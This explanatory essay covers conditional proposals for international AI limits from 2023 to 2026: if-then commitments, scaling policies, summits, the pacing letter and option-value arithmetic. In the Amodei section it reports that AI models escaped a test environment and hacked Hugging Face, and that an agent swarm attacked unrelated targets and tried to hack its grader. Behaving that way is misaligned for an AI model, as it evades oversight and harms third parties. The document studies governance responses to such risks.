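# Preparing Now and Binding Later: Conditional Positions on International Limits for AI

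## What a conditional position on international AI limits is

A conditional position on international limits for artificial intelligence (AI) holds that governments should build the capacity to limit AI now, but that binding limits should take effect only when agreed evidence of danger appears. Suppose two governments sign such an agreement. From the first day, each sends the other the results of the safety tests it runs on the most capable AI models built on its territory. At this stage, neither restricts what its companies may build. The agreement also names a danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If testers show that any model has this ability, both governments must stop every training run above an agreed size until the developers have protections in place. Governments have already built parts of the system for testing models and sharing results,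 but the cap on training runs remains a proposal.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers produce it in a training run, using thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Compute is the processing power this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes training compute as a key determinant of what a large model can do, and most proposals for limits therefore set a ceiling on it. As Scholefield, Martin and Barten explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), more compute tends to bring more capability, but algorithms also become more efficient, so a fixed ceiling would allow increasingly capable models unless somebody kept revising it. Under the European Union's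 AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk.

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced models, whether it is named for safety, security or standards. By early 2025, according to Scholefield and colleagues, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each had one. China had no official institute, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

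### The if-then commitment

The clause about the biological weapon follows the form of an if-then commitment, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. The developer promises that if an AI model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if they are not.

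Karnofsky's worked example shows how much detail X and Y need. His X, which he calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Roughly, this person has a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above, for instance, 10 percent. His Y requires the developer to release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice out of it, and to store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep the model.

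The delay has to begin before the model reaches the tripwire. A true test would have novices build and release a weapon, so testers use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these probably lacks the dangerous skill, but doing well doesn't prove that it has it. Karnofsky therefore describes a buffer, in which the delay starts once tests suggest that the capability is near. Much of his case for the approach depends on people being able to make this promise without agreeing on when the capability will arrive.

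### When states make the promise

A company can carry out an if-then commitment alone. Its staff test the model, and its managers decide what the results mean and whether to hold the model back. Some companies' policies also involve the board and mention outside audits. But Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thinks the approach will need regulation and likely international coordination. When states make such commitments to each other, they need someone both sides accept to do the measuring, and they also need someone to judge the results and someone to enforce the commitment.

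Measurement is a problem even among companies. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for comparing models across companies by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected the same day that companies split text into pieces, called tokens, of different sizes. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, the second model's average error is about 29 percent lower because the same total error is spread over more tokens. It therefore seems closer to a limit although it is no more capable. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, uses many more tokens per word, so a naive comparison would make its models seem closer to a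 limit than they are. Counting the error per character would remove most of this gap, and Pachocki did speak of perplexity "and other measurements". But two governments with rival companies would still have to negotiate which unit and which passages to use.

Secrecy makes it harder for states to test each other's models. The most serious tests require staff with security clearances and access to a model's inner workings. An institute may get that access only for models developed in its own jurisdiction, as Marta Ziosi and others point out in work that Scholefield and colleagues review. China and the United States would then each depend on the other's testers to learn what the other's models can do. An agreement would have to require each side's institute to accept the other's findings.

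Someone must also decide whether a given test result amounts to danger, since current tests cannot certify a model as safe, according to Britain's AI institute. Scholefield and colleagues would give that decision to a network of AI institutes. Heads of government have asked for less in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September. The signatories urge members of the United Nations (UN) to explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Under that wording, governments would meet when a threshold is crossed, but they would still have to decide what the crossing means.

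No higher authority could force the two governments to comply. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, each state must pause its own developers. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a LessWrong post advocating this type of treaty, argues that once the most powerful nations have signed, each has an interest in checking the others and making sure that nobody builds uncontrollable AI elsewhere. This seems right about watching a rival, but it gives less reason to expect a government to halt its own leading company, which is the harder part of the promise.

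### What governments build now, and what waits

The position combines preparatory capacity, which governments build now, with limits that would bind later. Preparatory capacity consists of the tools, staff, data and institutions that those limits would need.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For a cap on training runs, this mostly means tracking chips. Sellers report where the chips go, cloud companies report how much compute their customers use, satellite images and electricity records help locate large data centres, and inspectors visit. Engineers might also build tracking into the chips, but Scholefield and colleagues caution that this needs more research and that owners might have to replace or refit chips already in use.

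Shared testing means AI institutes examine the same models together or exchange their results. In 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

An incident channel is a standing line that governments use to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment piece in The Tribune, points out that its weakness is that the two countries share no definition of an AI incident. The Cold War hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

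The AI institutes supply most of the people for this work, since they employ the testers and can advise on where to set a trigger. As a network, they could also serve countries without their own testers.

Under a conditional position, a binding limit takes effect only after an agreed trigger occurs. A binding limit is a restriction on developing or deploying AI that a state or company is legally obliged to obey, such as a cap on the compute used in a training run or a ban on releasing a certain kind of model. The trigger is the observation or finding that brings the limit into force. Until it occurs, developers may build what they like, subject to other applicable laws.

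The difference between preparing for limits and imposing them is clearer in law than in engineering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a framework of technology and regulation for preventing training runs beyond a critical threshold. Verification would need much of the same equipment, because officials who can see who is conducting a large training run already have a good part of what they would need to stop it.

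### Three strengths of the position

Some people want binding limits now. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, drafts a global moratorium on AI development above a set amount of compute. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion, calls for an immediate ban on AI vastly more capable than humans. Others reject international limits altogether, as the US government did before the Delhi summit's declaration of February 2026. According to the Ecuadorian newspaper Expreso in *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026), the US joined the declaration only after negotiators had made the text voluntary.

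In the weakest form of the conditional position, governments build the tools for limiting AI now and decide later whether to use them. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies supported this approach in a July 2026 open letter, quoted by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. The request doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown, so a government could grant it in full without ever slowing AI development.

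The Finnish-Norwegian call goes a little further, because its signatories at least imagine thresholds. But the statement is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times notes in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22 who first endorsed it. Three days after the launch, in *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing and capacity-building at the UN but said that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

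In a stronger version, the parties agree on triggers in advance but do not give them legal force. The clearest examples come from companies. At the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In November 2026, Pachocki similarly proposed that developers commit to "common limits" that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, though The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki had not specified the first limit or a starting date.

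Governments could do the same in a joint declaration. This would settle what counts as danger while conditions are calm, which saves time later, but a party that walked away would break no law. Karnofsky even suggests that early voluntary commitments may contain an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the arrangement is close to building more capable models.

The strongest version is a treaty whose limits start at a trigger. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, developers of any model above a compute threshold would have to submit from the outset to tests of the model and audits of their security and management, and cloud companies would have to report their customers' use of compute. Only the pause depends on evidence. If the AI institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states must ensure that its development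 stops. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it can work only if both the United States and China join.

These versions require very different things of a government, but the dispute over all of them comes down to two questions. The first is whether the position is stable. Bodies that governments founded to prepare may begin to impose controls, and a government that promised to stop may prefer to continue once the trigger condition is met. The second is whether the position is a way of avoiding commitment, since a government can fund every institute and attend every meeting while its companies go on training larger models.

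## How conditional positions emerged, 2023 to 2026

The conditional position emerged in 2023, partly in response to calls for companies to stop at once. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, eight days earlier. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. No leading company announced a pause.

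The six-month pause was not tied to a particular danger. Someone who thought GPT-4 harmless had no reason to want a pause, and a company that joined would not have known what it had to show before resuming. The signatories did write that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. That was already a condition, but they did not say who would judge whether it was met, or by what test.

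### Scaling under preset conditions

In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" (scaling means training larger models on more compute). The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set protections for each level. Anthropic would test its models for signs that they were approaching the next level, and would pause if it could not yet provide that level's protections. ARC Evals, a research group that later became METR, urged other companies to adopt similar policies.

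This was the first corporate version of the if-then commitment. The pause lasts until the company has built the missing protections, so nobody has to set its length in advance or, as Karnofsky stressed, predict when the danger will come.

Advocates of testing also argued that hardly anyone would build a catastrophic model on purpose. More probably, its developers would wrongly believe it was safe, or they would know it was risky and go ahead because they expected somebody else to do something dangerous anyway. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. If rivals accepted the same test, it would also weaken the excuse for going ahead. Both benefits depended on a reliable test, which nobody had in 2023.

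Companies had a simpler reason to like the policies, which let them keep training in the meantime. This probably helps explain why some of them adopted the idea after ignoring the letter. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in May 2024.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments held their first summit on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they set no limits on those models. Britain and the United States each announced an AI institute, and the participants backed a scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter.

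A government could support the institutes and the report without conceding that the danger was real, since both were ways of finding out whether it was. That made them acceptable to countries that would not have agreed on what companies may build. But no government had said what it would do if the testers found that the danger was real.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The signatories promised to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system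 at all" when they could not bring its risks under those limits.

Companies from rival countries had now made the same conditional promise, which covered development as well as release. But each company would choose its own thresholds. It was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government, but no government had to approve the thresholds. When the sixteen signed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published such thresholds, and their commitments differed. Anthropic said it would pause if specified protections were not in place before it reached a threshold. OpenAI treated a pause as a last resort, and Google promised only to make a plan once it saw warning signs.

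The signatories had until the next summit, in France, to publish their policies. More of them did so, but the policies never converged. According to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they share no benchmark. Governments could have supplied one, since ministers from 27 countries and the EU had said in Seoul that they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks and take up the results in France.

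### The setbacks of 2025

The French hosts called the Paris meeting of February 2025 an "AI Action Summit" and focused mostly on investment, adoption and the public benefits of AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, and the summit ended without shared thresholds.

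The change in Washington mattered more than the change of hosts. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full page in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Wang and other technology executives had been making this argument for years. A government that accepts it will see even a promise to stop only after a dangerous test result as a handicap, because its rival might not stop. Trump's administration argued that international governance would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, and at the UN in September 2025 its representative rejected centralised international control of AI.

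The institutes survived under new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A government that rejects limits may still want an institute to test whether a model can help someone attack its power grid. The promises had less support, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not.

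### A request for the option to slow down

The idea returned in 2026 because AI companies reported that their models had begun to speed up AI research. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. These are the company's own figures, and writing code is only part of building a model. According to the summary of the paper in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic argued that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing the acceleration if it kept compounding. The company wanted there to be an option to slow down and a way for others to verify that a slowdown was happening.

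Preparation looks more urgent if development is speeding up. In another June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If officials start designing inspections only after a dangerous result, the next models may arrive before the inspections are ready. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei framed cooperation largely as an alliance of democracies that would keep autocracies out through supply chains and export controls. He was not yet thinking mainly of an agreement with China.

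In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools, so that it would be possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said they were turning to government because competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.

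The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day it had 1,224, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A tally from the evening of 28 July, which thezvi reproduces, counted 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that was about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. Most employees did not sign, but many of the most senior did, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

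Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's endorsement was conditional. The company said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed the letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

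The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one became necessary, but they were not asking for one now. Limiting the request in this way did much to attract signatures. As thezvi points out, the drafters separated preparing to intervene from intervening, wrote of pacing where earlier campaigners had written of a pause, and did not say how bad the worst outcomes might be. Someone could therefore sign without believing that the evidence yet justified a slowdown. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for slowing development, although he did not know "whether or when" that would be necessary. Another OpenAI employee wrote that he did not favour stopping, while a third, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

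These three people would probably disagree about any specific trigger, but they could all support the letter because it didn't name one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too cautious. In comments that thezvi quotes, he called it decent by the standards of 2024 but objected that it was "softpedaling" the danger.

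Other critics disputed that companies needed government tools at all. "They could just stop", wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. The signatories answer that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals, and Nolan reports experts saying that the companies wanted a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The letter's only answer was to make the effort international.

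Some also doubted that the tools were missing. A week later, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposed that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to each other's major AI companies, without waiting for cheat-proof technology. If that would work, the obstacle was a lack of political will, and a long programme of tool-building could become a reason to delay a decision.

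Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, made the request more strictly conditional in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweighed its drawbacks, and proposed that the government first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a model or company exceeded one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and toward making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. The preparations had to be worth having even if automated research never became dangerous, and they had to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody was likely to misuse. This version appeals to people who fear bad regulation about as much as they fear AI, since they lose little if the threshold is never reached.

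### Amodei's essay of September 2026

Six weeks after signing a letter that requested an option, Amodei said it was time to use it. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Under his version of pacing, companies would take enough time to build safeguards and to align their models, which means making them reliably do what their developers intend. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had done so.

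His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His second was that this process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, about which the public knew much more by then than in July. In August, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, described how OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, which the company discovered only after the hack. METR published its own investigation on 26 August. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents, AI models acting on their own over many steps, had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed some of its members for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. The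 damage was small. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much of his argument depends on this forecast, which is his own judgement of how fast capabilities will grow.

Amodei had not always thought a slowdown worthwhile. In January 2026, he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In September he still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way. Researchers could not have used the time to study such behaviour, and he compared the attempt to learning human psychology from experiments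 on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This argument supports waiting until a slowdown is both necessary and useful. It has some force against the 2023 letter, which had to explain what safety work a six-month pause would make possible. It has less force against preparing inspections and agreements early, because negotiators can start work before a model misbehaves.

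The essay proposes three steps, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR's, lasting access to its work on terms close to those of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
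2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this could break competition law, so it needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Only Anthropic's part of the first step took effect at once. It makes a company easier to watch but does not slow it down. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express adds that the comparison with banks Amodei relies on is imperfect, because a bank examiner works for the supervising authority, whereas an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators.

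Amodei is much more guarded about other countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his argument that American companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese ones are free to advance. He wants tighter controls on the export of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. He argues that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, both sides would have more room to negotiate limits later.

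Amodei would start with a narrow agreement with China, and his essay describes four levels. The first is a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. The second is testing powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The third is a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The fourth is a full pause, which he considers unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. In November he again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

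The responses showed that the parties needed for an agreement were far apart. Within two days the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company had endorsed the essay, though none named a rate of progress they would accept. Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War manual for containing China, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Global Times's reading was hostile, but a Chinese official had reason to ask why Beijing should trust a proposal for joint restraint that came with a plan to extend the American lead.

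Between July and September, Amodei changed his mind about the evidence. The letter's signatories had left open whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but he now held that the danger was clear enough to act on. He drew this conclusion himself from a trend and an accident, not from any agreed trigger, and Trump, who could look at the same events, drew the opposite one. Amodei's position was still conditional, because the slowdown he wanted had to wait for rival companies, for legal permission to coordinate and, at the international level, for China.

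Some supporters of a slowdown then reversed the order of the original position. In the 23 September piece in The Korea Times, slowing down is the "precondition and immediate goal". The time gained would go into verification against secret development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. Binding rules and an international body to enforce them would follow. But the first slowdown would have to rely on voluntary pledges, before anyone had built the means to check them.

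## The case for preparing now and binding later

People who want to prepare first argue that governments have to decide about limits before anyone can tell how dangerous the next models will be. In their view, a government in that position should put some resources into finding out, as long as it can still act on what it learns. They can hold this view without believing that AI is safe for now.

### The evidence dilemma

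The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by scientists for governments, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. If governments act on limited evidence, they may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared. After a sudden leap in capabilities, it may be too late to reduce the risk.

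Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the first error a little differently in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. This is a more serious charge, because a useless rule does little harm if the government drops it after a year, but an entrenched rule stays in force after everybody knows it doesn't work.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, recommends no policy, but it mentions early-warning systems that may ease the dilemma. Some trigger specific protections when new evidence of risk appears. Others require developers to supply evidence of safety before they release a model. When tests are inconclusive, developers can go ahead under the first design but not under the second. Most versions of the conditional position follow the first design, so they depend heavily on good tests.

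Some companies have taken a middle position, acting on doubt without proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Acting on doubt was presumably easier in this case because safeguards cost a company much less than a halt.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also applies the idea one risk at a time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) The company rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. For each risk, it either works on protections now or defers the matter until it knows more about the capabilities involved. Later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded or calls for a different remedy.

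Evidence also doesn't have to come from an accident. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends methods that engineers already use in nuclear safety and aircraft control, such as working through scenarios and estimating the probability of each failure. These methods let people assess a harm that has never happened, though the estimates are only as good as their assumptions.

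### A promise that sceptics can accept

In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky presents the if-then commitment as a compromise. People who expect a dangerous capability soon can sign because they expect the commitment to bring strong protections soon, while people who think the capability is decades away, or will never come, can sign because they expect to do little more than run some tests.

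The promise also helps with planning. A company that expects its models to reach a tripwire by a certain year can plan the security staff and research it will need by then. Governments could plan for inspectors in the same way. Some preparations would be useful even if nobody names the right danger in advance. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, would help against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of.

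Karnofsky calls the early commitments experiments and warns that many of the first tests and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two. He acknowledges that the commitments may not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years. He also acknowledges that they are poorly suited to some harms, especially those that build up through many small incidents, where there is no single moment at which to stop.

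Waiting for the research to be finished before writing any rules could mean a long delay. Karnofsky argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that mature risk management could take decades, as it did in other industries, and that the best evidence about dangerous models may not exist until the models do. He therefore finds it unrealistic to halt AI until the science is mature, and equally unappealing to leave AI unrestricted until then. He would have companies adopt imperfect practices early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products.

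Governments cannot revise so easily. Each change to a law means another political battle, and taking powers back from an agency may require one too. Karnofsky suggests starting with measures that governments can later expand or scale back. A law might require outside audits but leave the details to companies. An AI institute might have the money to hire good people and the right to publish its findings, but no power to enforce them. Legislators could decide later whether it had earned more power. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, so he is not a neutral judge of how much regulation AI companies need.

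A group of academics who were more suspicious of regulation made a similar proposal. In September 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence (*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, 2024). In the meantime, they wanted early-warning systems as soon as possible, combining laboratory tests with monitoring of real-world misuse. They also asked for a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses.

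The blueprint would let researchers who disagree about the probability of an AI-driven cyberattack work out together what governments should do if one became likely. The group set four milestones: a list of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk compared with existing tools such as search engines, a list of possible policies, and finally the blueprint. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls these milestones "unworkably vague". Some critics also see the demand for evidence as a bias towards inaction.

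The blueprint also has no way to make a government follow it. The newsletter Transformer welcomed its resemblance to if-then commitments but pointed out that the law may come too late if legislators start work only when a model crosses a tripwire and then need 24 months. It preferred a law that would require companies to write and keep such commitments, without fixing the particular tripwires. The law would then be in place before the evidence arrived, which is close to what states would do under the conditional position.

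### Option value

The economic idea behind this is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in 1974 for decisions about developing wilderness, and Claude Henry published a similar result that year.

Suppose a government can dam a valley and earn 10 for certain. Left alone, the valley is worth either 18 or nothing, with equal odds, so it is worth 9 on average. Comparing 10 with 9 favors building the dam. But if a survey next year will settle what the valley is worth, a government that waits can keep the valley if it is worth 18 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, which gives it 14 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than building now, minus whatever is lost by delaying a year. The gain comes from keeping both options open, since a flooded valley cannot be restored. A planner who works only with averages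 will therefore destroy too much, even if the planner does not mind risk.

Irreversible harm is a reason to restrict AI early. If a model contributes to a catastrophe, no later rule will undo it. A developer also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning implies that a government unsure about an irreversible step should prevent that step until it knows more.

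The same reasoning applies to rules that are hard to undo. A treaty or a powerful agency may outlast the fears that led governments to create it, and the research that a ban prevented in the meantime is lost. By this reasoning, a government that is unsure whether it needs such an agency should put off creating it. Option value alone cannot settle which of these two mistakes is worse, because that depends on how bad each would be and how hard it would be to correct.

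The conditional position is an attempt to avoid both mistakes for a while. It differs from simply waiting because governments have to prepare to keep the option of limiting AI open. If nobody records where advanced chips go, for example, governments that want to cap training runs five years later will not know where to send inspectors.

AI also differs from Arrow and Fisher's case, in which the knowledge arrives whether or not anybody builds. Some knowledge about AI comes from studying more capable models, which somebody has to build first. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in 2025, made this point in the debate over the company's revised policy, which dropped its promise to pause alone. He thought in hindsight that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point implied by Anthropic's original policy, because the world would have lost many chances to do useful safety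 research and averted almost no catastrophic risk. Amodei holds much the same view of a pause in 2023.

This is a judgement about something that did not happen, and both men have worked for a company that a pause would have stopped. It is still plausible, since the models of 2023 could do much less harm than later ones. The best counterargument is that an early pause might have set a valuable precedent, because governments that had once stopped AI development together would have found it easier to do so again.

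### A worked example

A small calculation shows how good the preparations must be. All its numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units of cost.

A government can bind AI developers now, which removes the danger completely but gives up benefits worth 10, or it can do nothing. The danger is real with probability 0.2, and if it is real and nobody stops it, it does 100 in harm. Doing nothing therefore has an expected harm of 20, the average over many such cases.

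The third choice is to prepare, which costs 1. If the danger turns out to be real, the government then tries to impose the limit. The limit comes in time and works with probability x, in which case it costs 10. Otherwise, the cost is the full 100.

| Policy | Cost if the danger is not real | Cost if the danger is real | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 |
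| Prepare now, bind later | 1 | 11 if the limit works, 101 if it fails | 21 − 18x |

The last entry is 1 + 0.2 × (10x + 100(1 − x)). Preparing beats doing nothing if x is above 0.06, so even poor preparations are worth making, but it beats binding now only if x is above 0.61.

The later limit works only if somebody recognises the danger in time, the parties can verify compliance, and the governments keep their promise. If each step has a 0.85 chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, then x is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.614. That is barely enough to favour preparing, which then has an expected loss of 9.95, compared with 10 for binding now. Somebody could therefore be fairly confident about each step and still have almost no reason to prefer the whole plan.

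Few supporters have put a number on any of these chances. One estimate appears in the discussion of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 essay by Paul Christiano, who helped develop these policies. According to that estimate, very good policies would reduce risk tenfold, a figure that reflects the probability of getting strong evidence of danger before a catastrophe. That corresponds to roughly 0.9 for the first chance, assuming the policies are very good. The other two chances would then have to be about 0.82 each.

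The required x also depends on how much danger a person sees. Someone who puts the probability that the danger is real at 0.05 should prefer preparing to binding now, whatever x is. At a probability of 0.5, x has to exceed 0.91, so each of the three chances has to be about 0.97. If the probability stays at 0.2 but the loss from the catastrophe would be 1,000, x has to exceed 0.96. This qualifies Karnofsky's compromise. People who disagree about the danger can sign the same promise, but those who fear the worst need it to be far more reliable and have good reason to reject a version that would satisfy everyone else.

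### When binding now is not available

In the calculation so far, the government could choose to bind. In practice, people who want a limit now have to campaign for one and may fail, as they did in 2023. Let q be their chance of success, and suppose that failure leaves the world with no preparations. The expected cost of campaigning is then 10q + 20(1 − q), or 20 − 10q. Preparing is better if x is above (1 + 10q)/18.

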